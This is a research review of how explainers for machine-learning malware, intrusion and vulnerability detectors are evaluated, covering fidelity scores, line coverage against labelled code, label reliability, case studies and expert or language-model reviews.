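The table below covers twelve papers from 2025 and 2026, found by searching the preprint server arXiv for explainable detection of malware, intrusions, vulnerabilities and phishing. The sample is not a full survey. Some searches included the word "fidelity", so fidelity tests are probably more common in the sample than in the field as a whole.

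Eight of the papers test fidelity, including the comparison of explainers by Kalakoti and colleagues, two malware studies by Shokouhinejad and colleagues, and XSEC. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) and *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also explain malware detectors that read programs as graphs. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) explains alerts about suspicious activity on a computer, and *UNAD+* (2026) explains alerts about network traffic.

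The other four papers rely on different evidence. *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention* (2025) looks for the malicious code inside an app. The other three use language models. *eX-NIDS* (2025) uses them to explain malicious network flows, *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) to turn LIME's output into plain language, and *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) to describe possible weaknesses in source code.

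| Paper | Main evidence about the explanations |
|---|---|
| Shokouhinejad and colleagues (combined detector) | Fidelity+ and fidelity− |
| *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* | Fidelity+ and fidelity− |
| *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* | Fidelity+, fidelity− and a score that combines them |
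| Shokouhinejad and colleagues (consistency) | Fidelity, its variation, accuracy on the explanation alone, one visual example |
| Dhanuka and Rastogi | Fidelity, run time, one attack as a case study |
| Shreekumar and colleagues | Fidelity, sparsity, stability, run time, a case study |
| Kalakoti and colleagues | Fidelity, sensitivity, complexity, agreement with analysts |
| *UNAD+* | Fidelity of a surrogate, with stability and plausibility judged from examples |
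| *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention* | Match with malicious code that people had tagged |
| *eX-NIDS* | Correctness, relevance and consistency for 50 malicious flows |
| *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* | Two reviewers' check of 420 explanations against the code |
| *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* | Worked examples |

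Fidelity is the most common entry in the table, but five of the eight papers that test it also report something else. No entry covers an attacker who tries to mislead the explainer.

The paper on the combined detector is the clearest example of measuring only fidelity. Shokouhinejad and colleagues call fidelity+ and fidelity− together "a comprehensive evaluation of explanation quality". They also ran a robustness test, adding up to 30% fake edges to the program graphs, and the detector's accuracy fell by only 2.1 percentage points. But this tests the detector, and the explanations could have changed completely without affecting the result.

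An older survey, by Nadeem and colleagues in 2022, has stronger evidence that fidelity is not always tested. They reviewed 75 security studies, chosen from more than 300 papers to represent each problem area. They wrote that security researchers had sometimes overlooked fidelity, and cited a malware study and an intrusion-detection study as examples. Only 14% of the literature they reviewed included user studies, with a median of eight participants. The 17 studies that didn't specify who the explanations were for seemed to concentrate heavily on fidelity. This makes sense, because it is hard to test whether an explanation is understandable without knowing who will use it.

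The pattern is similar outside security. *Position* (2026), which used a language model to survey explainability papers, found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included user studies. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched much more widely and found that only 128 of 18,254 papers tested explanations on people. The two results aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that such tests are rare.

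### PROVEX: two scores and one attack

A common way to evaluate an explainer is to report fidelity scores and then describe one successful example. Dhanuka and Rastogi did this for PROVEX, which explains alerts from KAIROS. KAIROS is a detector that monitors events on a computer, such as one program starting another or writing to a file. It represents these events as edges in a graph and predicts the type of each one from its context. Events it predicts badly get high anomaly scores, and KAIROS raises an alert when enough high scores build up over linked 15-minute windows. PROVEX uses three explainers (GraphMask, GNNExplainer and a new one called VA-TGExplainer) to find the edges that most influenced those scores.

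Dhanuka and Rastogi report a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15 for GNNExplainer. Removing the highlighted edges therefore took away most of the signal, while keeping only those edges preserved most of it, which is evidence that the edges matter to KAIROS. But it is hard to tell how good 0.82 is without knowing the score for randomly chosen edges, a comparison they leave to future work.

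It is also unclear what the scores measure. In the description of the method, high sufficiency is good because it means the highlighted edges alone still trigger the alarm. In the results, sufficiency has its usual meaning, here a fall in the model's "probability", so a low value is good. The sample output in the appendix gives one event a sufficiency of 0.81, which is good under the first definition but bad under the second.

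The paper doesn't specify which probability the scores use, and they may use a rescaled anomaly score instead. If the anomaly score is the usual cross-entropy loss, −log(probability), the scores can't be based on the probability that KAIROS gave to the event that actually happened. At the paper's threshold of 5.016 for a highly anomalous event, that probability is already below 1%, so it couldn't fall by 0.82.

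A second test is easier to interpret. Dhanuka and Rastogi removed edges that GraphMask had scored, one at a time, and ran KAIROS again:

| Removed edge | GraphMask score | Fall in anomaly score | Alert remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server to command shell | 0.85 | 78% | No |
| Command shell to library file | 0.79 | 52% | No |
| Command shell to outside address | 0.72 | 41% | No |
| Remote-login service to log | 0.12 | 3% | Yes |
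| Task scheduler to temporary file | 0.08 | 1% | Yes |

The last two edges, which GraphMask rated as unimportant, act as a control, and removing them had almost no effect. But the test covers only five edges from one attack.

That attack is also the case study. The first three edges form a believable story in which an intruder uses the web server to open a command shell, plants a file and sends data out. The story matches what is known about the attack, so the explanation did point to malicious activity here. But one success can't show how often explanations would do this, and the match doesn't prove that KAIROS relied on those events.

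Neither the scores nor the case study can show whether PROVEX would help an analyst investigate faster. Dhanuka and Rastogi acknowledge that they ran no formal user study and their usability claims rest on intuition and limited feedback.

The evaluation also does not measure stability, although Dhanuka and Rastogi had noticed that small changes in an explainer's starting values could make it choose different edges. They developed VA-TGExplainer partly for this reason, but they report the two fidelity scores only for GNNExplainer, one of the standard methods that VA-TGExplainer was meant to improve on.

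### Cost and missing labels

A well-documented reason for relying on fidelity is that analysts' time is expensive. Nadeem and colleagues found that many studies measured qualities such as fidelity and efficiency instead of understandability, which takes analysts' time to assess. Analysts could need a full day to get used to even a simple tool that plotted errors and listed the most anomalous events. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review from outside security, likewise found that many authors preferred numerical measures because tests with people were slow, costly and hard to organise. Authors could also calculate these measures while still developing their systems.

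Ease of automation can't explain why a paper would measure fidelity alone. A fidelity test needs only a detector, an explainer, some inputs and a script, but sparsity, stability and run time are also easy to automate. Shreekumar and colleagues measured all four on a laptop.

Skipping one of these tests is sometimes justified. Shokouhinejad and colleagues explained their combined detector with only Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, which normally give the same explanation every time. Rerunning them to test stability would have revealed very little.

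There is also good evidence that labels for the right explanation are scarce. Nadeem and colleagues note that ground truth is hard to obtain in many security applications. In *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention*, people had to tag malicious code in real apps by hand, and the paper criticises two earlier methods for relying only on artificially generated malware. *UntrustVul* (2025) reports that no earlier method could automatically assess whether a vulnerability detector's explanation was plausible, meaning that it highlighted code relevant to the actual flaw.

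Fidelity tests avoid this problem because they compare the detector's outputs with each other. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems for Health* (2025) describes them as approximations for real situations in which nobody has a ground-truth explanation. However, stability, sparsity and run time don't need labels either. Scarce labels and expensive analysts may be why few papers check explanations against known malicious code or test them on users, but they don't explain why a paper would leave out measures that are easy to compute automatically.

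### Formulas, rankings and precedent

Another possible reason is that the other criteria lack agreed formulas, which is a problem for explanations in prose. *Towards Explainable Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for evaluating explanations of vulnerabilities, so two of its authors and the language model GPT-3.5 scored the explanations against criteria defined for the study.

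But fidelity doesn't have an agreed formula either. Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight competing measures of it, and even the two malware papers by Shokouhinejad and colleagues define fidelity+ and fidelity− differently from each other. Löfström and colleagues found no thresholds for any criterion, so thresholds don't distinguish fidelity from the other criteria.

A lack of formulas explains at most part of why fidelity is often the only criterion measured. Usable formulas for some other criteria have existed since Warnecke and colleagues published theirs in 2019. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends evaluating explainers against those criteria, although its list leaves out explainer completeness. Still, researchers don't always use the formulas. *UNAD+*, for instance, concludes from repeated inspection of selected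 cases that LIME's explanations "appeared broadly consistent".

Reviewers and readers may also favor comparisons that use a single score, which makes it easy to rank a new method above older ones, whereas six scores usually give a less clear ranking. This is a plausible inference, but the surveys above didn't test what reviewers or readers favor.

A combined score also doesn't show which of its components caused a difference. In *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks*, the score that combines fidelity+ and fidelity− was 0.675 for one graph of the program but 0.030 for a more detailed graph. Most of this gap came from fidelity+. The paper also calculated its explanation scores only for programs that the detector had classified correctly, which excludes false alarms and missed attacks, for which an analyst may need an explanation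 most.

Some researchers probably also measure only fidelity because earlier papers did. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* repeats, almost word for word, the fidelity formulas from the combined-detector paper and the claim that they provide a comprehensive evaluation. This suggests that some researchers reuse an existing evaluation without reconsidering what it should cover, but two papers with matching passages are weak evidence about the whole field.

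### Is an unfaithful explanation useless?

The best argument for measuring only fidelity is that an unfaithful explanation is useless, whatever its other merits. Shreekumar and colleagues make a version of this argument about explainers that were sparser than XSEC but generally less faithful. The launcher-icon explanation of the toy app is an extreme case because it is very sparse but wrong.

Other researchers give reasons to put fidelity first. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations make users more satisfied even when the explanations are wrong, so a satisfaction survey can't replace a test of correctness. *EGAMA-RC* (2026) describes a malware system that handles a file differently when the explanation for that file is unstable. The paper treats stability as useful evidence only if other checks, including fidelity tests,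 support it.

But the defence shows only that fidelity is necessary. Nadeem and colleagues argue that people are also unlikely to use an explanation they can't understand, even if it is correct. If the defence justified measuring only fidelity, this argument would justify measuring only understandability. It is more reasonable to test fidelity first and then use other criteria to choose among the explainers that pass.

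Inaccurate explanations can also be useful for some purposes. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, language models wrote several explanations of each piece of code, and a detector received these together with the code. Switching the language model between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B changed the detector's F1 score by at most 0.8 percentage points. The paper suggests that the detector could still find useful evidence when one explanation was incomplete or contained unsupported details. These explanations describe the code rather than a detector's verdict, so the result doesn't refute the defence for an analyst who wants to know what caused an alarm, but it does show that the defence doesn't cover every use of an explanation.

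Finally, the argument for measuring only fidelity supports measuring it well, and a single score may not do that. Comparing PROVEX's explanations with randomly chosen edges would need no analysts or labels, so the usual reasons for a narrow evaluation don't justify leaving this comparison out.

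## Does a faithful explanation point to the malicious or vulnerable code?

An explanation can pass a fidelity test without highlighting anything malicious or vulnerable. A second kind of test compares the explanation with ground truth about the code, such as the lines that contain a known vulnerability or the behaviour that makes an app malware.

An explanation may fail to point to the malicious or vulnerable code because the explainer misidentifies what the detector relied on, or because the explainer identifies this correctly but the detector relied on the wrong things. Suppose investigators establish that the toy app is malicious only because it sends SMS messages to premium numbers. The rationale {3, 4} misses this behaviour completely, although it faithfully explains the detector's verdict.

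A match doesn't prove fidelity either. An explainer that highlighted every call to a risky function such as strcpy, without running the detector, would often mark vulnerable lines.

### Line coverage

*Beyond Fidelity*, the most detailed early study of this question, tested ten explainers on seven vulnerability detectors. Five were tested on the four detectors that read programs as graphs, and the other five on the three that read code as a sequence of tokens. None of the detectors was built on a large language model, so the results describe an earlier generation of detectors. The study took its test data from SARD, a collection of mostly artificial programs with known flaws, and BigVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities.

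The study measured line coverage, the share of the relevant code that the explanation includes:

line coverage = (labelled lines or tokens in the explanation) / (all labelled lines or tokens)

It calculated this separately for triggering lines, where the flaw takes effect, and fixing lines, which a patch changes. The two can be far apart. One SARD function copies 99 characters from a buffer that holds only 50. It copies them on line 9, but the fix changes lines 3 to 5, which set up the buffer. An explanation could cover all the fixing lines and miss the triggering line.

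GNNExplainer's explanations of the detector IVDetect on SARD had a fidelity between 74% and 92%, but their coverage of triggering lines ranged from 7% to 64%, and their coverage of fixing lines from 18% to 66%. The study concludes that fidelity alone is not enough to evaluate explainers of vulnerability detectors.

These ranges are probably wide because the explanations varied in length, from one to seven nodes of the program graph. In a later experiment on fewer samples, GNNExplainer's coverage of triggering lines rose from 3% with one node to 68% with seven, while its fidelity fell from 90% to 57%. A single node can't cover several labelled lines, so very low coverage doesn't always mean the explanation is bad.

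It is more informative to compare explanations of the same length with random selection and with the best possible choice. These are the results for SySeVR, one of the detectors that read tokens, on SARD with seven tokens per explanation:

| Explainer | Fidelity (high is good) | Coverage of fixing lines (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Gradient × input | 0.65 | 0.19 |
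| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Random selection | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Best possible choice | – | 0.86 |

LIME had the highest fidelity and DeepLIFT the lowest, but DeepLIFT covered slightly more of the fixing lines than LIME. All five explainers had slightly better coverage than random selection.

On the graph detectors, every explainer except Grad-CAM usually covered fewer triggering lines than random selection did. Random selection also scored well on fidelity− for these detectors, so a good fidelity− score is weak evidence that an explanation will help someone find the flaw.

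### Detectors that learned the usual repair

*Beyond Fidelity* also tested the detectors without any explainer, which makes the results easier to interpret. The researchers took 100 correctly flagged SARD samples for each of six types of weakness and repaired them by hand in new ways. In the copying example, the dataset's own repair enlarges the first buffer to 100 characters, while one of the new repairs keeps that buffer unchanged and copies only 50 characters.

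The detectors correctly classified 10% to 32% of the hand-repaired samples, 55 to 87 percentage points less than for the dataset's own repairs. The new repairs used only tokens that already appeared in SARD, so unknown tokens can't explain the drop. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise the usual repair rather than the flaw. For such a detector, even a perfectly faithful explanation might not show a programmer what is wrong with the code.

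One detector, DeepWuKong, was also sensitive to how variables were numbered. It replaces variable names with labels such as VAR1 and VAR2 before processing the code. When the researchers changed the order of these labels in one example, DeepWuKong misclassified both the vulnerable version and the repaired one.

Another experiment is less convincing. The researchers masked one to three random nodes or tokens at a time and looked at the changes that flipped the verdict. Depending on the detector, 43% to 90% of these changes touched neither triggering nor fixing lines. But most of a function is usually neither, so most random changes would miss the labelled lines anyway. The researchers don't report how many of all the changes missed them, so it is hard to tell whether 90% is high.

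### Artefacts in security data

Detectors can learn shortcuts like these because the training data contain them. In the PDF data for Mimicus+, Warnecke and colleagues found JavaScript in 88% of malicious documents and 6% of harmless ones. The dataset has 5,000 documents of each kind, so a rule that flagged every PDF with JavaScript would be right 91% of the time.

JavaScript is a relevant clue, since attackers often use it in malicious PDFs. But a detector that depends on it can miss an attack that avoids or hides JavaScript. Other influential features, such as the number of boxes in US letter size, had no obvious connection to security.

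The other detectors had similar problems. Explanations of harmless apps in Drebin+ often listed a touchscreen, a launcher entry and permission to use the internet, although malicious apps frequently have all three. For VulDeePecker, the explainers highlighted many semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which suggests the detector had memorised details of its training data.

On DAMD, two explainers did point to malicious code. For every sample of the Android malware family GoldDream, Integrated Gradients and LRP highlighted the same sequence of instructions. The sequence belongs to a method that intercepts incoming text messages and calls and stores the information, which the malware then sends to an outside server. These two explainers also had by far the best descriptive accuracy on DAMD. A faithful explanation can therefore lead an analyst to the malicious code if the detector has learned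 to recognise it.

### Scoring detectors by where their explanations land

Some recent studies turn the test around and use explanations to judge the detector. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, propose a score called detection alignment. They add up the attributions of the tokens in each line and rescale the results to lie between 0 and 1. The score for a function is then:

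detection alignment = Σ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σ max(rₗ, gₗ)

Here rₗ is the relevance of line l, and gₗ is 1 if the line is vulnerable and 0 if it isn't. A score of 1 means that only the vulnerable lines have relevance and that each has the maximum value. Vulnerable functions that the detector misses score 0.

Pintore and colleagues trained three detectors on each of three datasets and tested all of them on BigVul. They explained each detector in four ways: with attention weights from its first layer, with attention weights from its last layer, with a version of LRP for transformers, and with Integrated Gradients. The detectors trained on BigVul itself had these results:

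| Detector | F1 score | Detection alignment across the four explanations |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.094 to 0.124 |
| LineVul | 0.91 | 0.085 to 0.121 |
| CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.078 to 0.122 |

No combination of detector, training data and explainer scored above 0.14. Pintore and colleagues conclude that most of the correct verdicts depend on lines without a vulnerability.

That conclusion may be too strong, because detection alignment heavily penalises relevance spread thinly over many lines. If the one vulnerable line in a 40-line function has a relevance of 1 and every other line has 0.2, the score is 1 / (1 + 39 × 0.2), or about 0.11. The explanation ranks the right line first, but its score is as low as those in the table. The detectors also processed only the first 510 tokens of each function. This cut off part of 426 functions, about 40% of the vulnerable ones, and no explanation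 could point to a flaw in the missing part.

One example does suggest that a detector learned an artefact. A CodeBERT detector trained on the Devign dataset flagged a function containing an unsafe strcpy call, but the explanation gave high relevance to other lines, including a memcpy call. Among Devign's 10,018 vulnerable samples, memcpy appears in 766 and strcpy in only 36. But memcpy is a useful clue only if it is rarer in harmless code, and the paper doesn't report how often it appears there.

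*UntrustVul* examined about 115,000 alerts from four detectors on four datasets. It measured the overlap between the highlighted lines E and the vulnerable lines G as intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (lines in both E and G) / (lines in E or G)

The researchers called an alert untrustworthy if it correctly flagged a vulnerable function but its explanation had an IoU of 0.5 or less. Between 64% and 93% of the alerts were untrustworthy, depending on the detector and dataset. This is a strict standard. If a function has one vulnerable line and the explanation highlights that line and one other, the IoU is exactly 0.5 and the alert counts as untrustworthy.

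The detectors' confidence was almost no help in spotting these alerts. Its correlation with IoU on BigVul was between −0.19 and 0.11. LineVul flagged one function with almost 100% confidence, but the flawed line received only 8% of the importance. Another detector, SVulD, flagged the same function with 94% confidence and gave that line 32%, more than any other line.

The researchers then built a tool that finds untrustworthy alerts without being told where the vulnerability is. The tool first checks whether each highlighted line resembles vulnerable lines from the past. It then traces the program's data and control flow to see whether the other highlighted lines affect any of the lines that matched. Alerts that depend mostly on unconnected lines get a low score.

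The tool's F1 scores of at least 82% are less impressive than they look, because labelling every alert untrustworthy would give an F1 score of about 95% if 90% of alerts were untrustworthy. A better measure is how often the tool scores a randomly chosen untrustworthy alert below a randomly chosen trustworthy one, which was between 72% and 88% of the time.

These low overlaps don't show which of the two causes is responsible, because the highlighted lines came from attention weights or GNNExplainer, and either could misrepresent what the detector relied on. *UntrustVul* states that it judges whether explanations are plausible, not whether they are faithful.

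### Telling the two causes apart

The clearest way to separate the causes is to use a detector whose reasons are known. Anyone can read the toy detector's rule, so if an explanation credits the launcher icon, the explainer is at fault. Some newer detectors for real apps also aim to make their reasons known. *From Signals to Behaviors* (2026) presents an Android malware detector that bases each verdict on specific behaviours and the code that carries them out. A tester could run an explainer on such a detector and compare the explanation with the detector's recorded reasons, provided the record is complete.

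A detector's reasons remain partly unknown even when it takes explanations as input. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* reports that removing the written explanations from its detector's input lowered the F1 score from 77.2% to 67.1%. The detector clearly uses the explanations, but the test doesn't show which statements it relies on. A separate detector trained on code alone scored 69.9%, so some of the drop probably occurred because the first detector hadn't learned to handle code without explanations.

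Testers can also get known answers by planting features. They learn something about what the detector relies on if they plant a trigger in its training data, as in the trend tests, but they learn only about the app if they plant malicious code in it. *MalLoc* (2025) uses planted code in MalApp, an Android app that its developers wrote from scratch to include behaviours such as stealing private data. They know exactly which methods are malicious, but an explanation that misses those methods could still be correct if the detector relies on something else.

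Another option is to change what the detector learns and see whether the explanations follow. *Beyond Fidelity* retrained detectors on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions that differed almost only in the fixing lines. Explanations that track the detector should then include more of those lines. For the detector Reveal, coverage with seven nodes changed as follows:

| Explainer | Coverage of fixing lines before retraining | After retraining |
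|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| PGExplainer | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The first three explainers, which work from the network's internal values, changed in the expected direction. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which learn masks, did not, so they may be partly at fault. The pattern was less clear for IVDetect, where DeepLIFT's coverage fell and PGExplainer's rose. It is also unclear how much retraining changed what Reveal bases its predictions on, because masking the fixing lines lowered its score slightly less after retraining than before.

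Comparing several explainers on one detector is easier because it needs no retraining. Any difference in their coverage must come from the explainers, but if they all miss the flaw, the detector is the most likely cause. For example, the detector Reveal correctly flagged a function in curl that contained a faulty subtraction, but none of five explainers highlighted the faulty line. This suggests that the problem lies in Reveal but doesn't prove it, because explainers can share a weakness.

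Ganz (2021) made a larger comparison of nine general explainers and three designed for graphs, using vulnerability detectors based on graph neural networks. The graph explainers' results related better to the meaning of the code. That makes them more useful to a security expert if the detector relies on meaningful code, but it doesn't prove they are more faithful.

When a system has several models, researchers can find the source of an error by replacing one model's output with the right answer. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) studies a system in which a detector flags a function, a second model writes out the suspicious line, and a language model explains the flaw. In 90.83% of cases, the written line did not exactly match any line in the source code, so the system chose the most similar real line. This guarantees that the chosen line exists, but not that it is the vulnerable one.

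For 50 vulnerable functions, Le and Huynh gave the language model the correct line and type of weakness. Two raters found the resulting explanations better supported by evidence than those based on the predicted line, so the earlier models had caused some of the errors. But unsupported claims were still common even with the correct information, and the earlier models can't have caused those.

### How reliable is the ground truth?

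A mismatch can also occur because the ground truth is wrong. SARD marks its vulnerable lines, but most real projects don't, so researchers usually infer them from patches. They typically label as vulnerable the lines that a patch deletes or changes. They also label existing lines connected to the code it adds, because many patches only add a missing check, which leaves no faulty line to mark.

Patches often include changes unrelated to the vulnerability. To collect reliable examples of vulnerable lines for its tool, *UntrustVul* started with 8,736 vulnerable functions from BigVul. It used a language model to compare each patch with the description of the vulnerability, which left 4,695 functions. Checks with static analysis tools, which look for flaws without running the code, left 2,706, or 31% of the original set. The rejected labels weren't necessarily wrong, since these tools miss many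 flaws. *UntrustVul* was less thorough in cleaning the labels it used to judge whether an alert was trustworthy, with steps such as removing comments and changes in spacing.

Errors in labelling whole functions are also common. *Beyond Fidelity* cites earlier research that found error rates of 20% to 71% in datasets of real vulnerabilities, and Pintore and colleagues report that only 24% of Devign's labels for vulnerable functions are accurate. Such errors can teach the detector the wrong patterns and make a correct explanation look wrong. They would also carry over into any proof about explainers that starts from these labels.

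For malware, the ground truth often describes behaviour instead of lines of code. *Malaika* (2026) uses a benchmark of 230 malicious and 25 harmless Android apps whose behaviours analysts have checked. One of its scores measures how well the behaviours in a generated report match the known ones. This score is closer to what an analyst wants to know, but a correct description of an app's behaviour doesn't show that a detector relied on it.

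Expert reports are probably the best large-scale source of malware labels. In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 276 of them to label 8,172 malicious Android apps from 187 families. They also checked two tools that combine the names given by many antivirus programs. AVClass2 disagreed with the experts on 42.51% of the apps it assigned to a family, and ClarAVy on 37.11%. For 25.38% of the apps that both tools assigned to a family, the tools agreed with each other but contradicted the experts. Agreement between automatic labels is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

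The mistakes carried over to models trained on these labels. Two classifiers assigned about 97% of apps to the right family when trained on the expert labels, but only about 60% when trained on ClarAVy's labels.

Experts make mistakes too. Kaspersky called one app Youzicheng and IBM called it Cookiethief, and their reports described quite different behaviour. Bai and colleagues couldn't determine which was right, so they left the app out. Their labels also give only each app's family name, so they can't be used to check whether an explanation points to the malicious code.

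## What can case studies and expert reviewers establish?

Reliable labels for malicious or vulnerable code are scarce, so researchers often describe one explanation in detail or ask experts to judge a sample. The results are easier to understand than a fidelity score, but it's easy to conclude too much from them.

### What one example can prove

A case study proves that an explainer can produce a good explanation. It can also refute a general claim or show how an error came about. But it can't show how often good explanations occur, or whether another explainer would have done just as well.

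If an explainer gives useful explanations for only 10% of apps, a researcher who looks through 20 apps still has an 88% chance of finding at least one explanation worth publishing. Choosing one app at random would be fairer, but at 95% confidence, a single success would rule out only success rates below 5%. Twenty successes on 20 random apps would rule out rates below 86%.

The result of a case study can depend on the example. *Malaika* presents a system of language-model agents that writes reports on Android apps. The system misclassified 16% of the spyware in its benchmark but all of the rootkits, so a case study of one spyware app could be very misleading.

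Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TraceRAG*, tested the design of their system on a single app. TraceRAG uses language models to describe each method in an Android app, search the descriptions for suspicious behaviour and write a report. When the researchers skipped the steps that split and clean the code, the number of behaviours it found fell from seven to two. They conclude that these steps improve accuracy, but the app was heavily obfuscated and contained 86,035 pieces of code after splitting, so the steps might help much less with a small, readable app.

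A case study is more informative alongside a larger sample. *Malaika* includes a case study of an app called GolfSpy and an audit of 20 apps. Both count how often a system attributed to an app a technique that isn't documented for the app's malware family. For GolfSpy, Malaika made three such attributions and the coding agent Claude Code made nine. Across all 20 apps the totals were 37 and 119, a similar ratio, so GolfSpy was fairly typical. The audit also found that Claude Code identified about twice as many documented techniques as Malaika (157 compared with 75), an advantage that counting errors in one app would not have shown.

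### Selection, hindsight and plausibility

The choice of examples can distort a user study too. *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) asked ten people to compare WAVES, a tool that locates vulnerable code, with an older tool, LineVul. The study compared correct predictions from WAVES with incorrect ones from LineVul. This can show that a correct prediction helps more than an incorrect one, but not which tool is correct more often.

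Hindsight can mislead a reader who already knows that a program is malicious. For the toy app, the set {1, 2} suggests that the app steals the phone's identity and sends it by SMS, {3, 4} that it fetches hidden code from an attacker's server, and {1, 3} that hidden code sends the messages. All three stories are believable, but {1, 3} isn't enough for the verdict. Reviewers could guard against hindsight by writing down what they expect to find before they see the explanation.

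Plausible explanations can also make people less critical. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging the content of each one. When the model was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. This is another reason not to rely on user satisfaction surveys.

An explanation can describe code correctly and still support a false alarm. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), experts rated 90% of the explanations of a code scanner's warnings as accurate. But *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) describes a preliminary study in which such explanations presented false positives as real vulnerabilities and occasionally contradicted the scanner. The paper attributes this to the language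 model being given only an isolated piece of code.

### What expert ratings show

Zhang and colleagues asked specialists from Google's Android Security Team to review TraceRAG's reports on apps already flagged as malware. They shared 42 reports and received 31 responses covering 24 apps. Not everyone answered every question:

| Question about the report | Yes | No | Unsure | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
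| Did it identify the malicious methods? | 56% | 16% (missed key ones) | 28% | 25 |
| Was its final verdict accurate? | 53% | 17% | 30% | 30 |
| Did its behaviours match the specialist's own analysis? | 66% | 21% | 14% | 29 |
| Did it cover all the major types of behaviour? | 73% | 7% | 20% | 30 |

The first row covers only confirmed malware. Its 56% is 14 of 25 responses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 73%, even if we treat the responses as independent. The specialists rated their confidence in their own evaluation at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 24 of the 31 responses, so many of the unsure answers may reflect how hard the reports were to check.

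The specialists gave the highest usefulness score, 4.83 out of 5, to the section with basic information about the app. The detailed analyses scored 3.69. The specialists didn't rate another system's reports for comparison, so it's hard to tell whether 3.69 is good.

*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* compared explanations by two language models. The researchers chose three functions from each of ten categories of weakness. Each model wrote seven explanations per function, covering aspects such as data flow and memory access, and two reviewers checked them against the code:

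| Model | Fully correct (first reviewer) | Fully correct (second reviewer) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 205 of 210 | 209 of 210 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 122 of 210 | 138 of 210 |

After reconsidering their disagreements, the reviewers gave the same correctness label to 349 of the 420 explanations, or 83.1%. The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

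Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned the same mix of labels at random. Kappa was 0.501, which implies a pₑ of about 66%. Chance agreement is high because both reviewers rated most explanations as correct.

The 83.1% agreement between the reviewers combines two very different rates, 97% to 98% for GPT-5.4 and 68% to 69% for DeepSeek. One reviewer rated only five of GPT-5.4's explanations as less than fully correct and the other only one, so they can have disagreed on at most six. At least 65 of the 71 disagreements must therefore concern DeepSeek.

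But the near-perfect agreement on GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that the reviewers could recognise a flawed explanation, because the first reviewer found only five and the second only one. Kappa for GPT-5.4 alone would be 0.33 if that one was among the first reviewer's five, and −0.01 if it was not.

### Language models as judges

A language model can check far more explanations than a person can. In *AsmRAG*, Karbab (2026) used one to evaluate a malware detector that looks for functions similar to those in known malware. The detector picks one suspicious function, called the anchor, and a language model explains the anchor by comparing it with its closest known match.

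Karbab split 500 explanations into 2,148 claims and had Claude Opus 4.5 judge each claim against the code of both functions. Karbab withheld the malware family, the name of the system that had written the explanation, and the ratings of other claims from the same explanation. Each claim was judged three times, and Karbab used the majority label. Claude rated 91.1% of the claims as supported, 6.3% as partially supported and 2.6% as unsupported.

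Only 0.5% of claims about details such as registers and constants were unsupported, compared with 7.3% of claims about behaviour, such as how the malware communicates with its controller. Claims about behaviour are probably the ones an analyst most wants to use.

The three runs agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82, but repeated runs of one model can make the same mistakes. Karbab therefore had a reverse engineer with 11 years of experience label 200 of the claims. The expert and the judge disagreed on 19, and Karbab reports a kappa of 0.81.

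These numbers are hard to reconcile. If the expert and the judge both used the three labels about as often as the judge did overall, they would agree on 83% of claims by chance. Agreement on 181 of 200 claims would give a kappa of only about 0.43. The 200 claims may have included far more doubtful cases than the full set, but Karbab describes them as a random sample drawn in proportion to the types of claim.

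Checking explanations against source code gives more independent evidence. Karbab took 120 explanations of programs whose source was available and tested whether each algorithm or constant named in them appeared in the source file. Of 527 such claims, 11 (2.1%) were fabricated. A typical error was to call a custom hash function "CRC-32". The check can miss errors because a named algorithm might appear elsewhere in the file but not in the anchor function.

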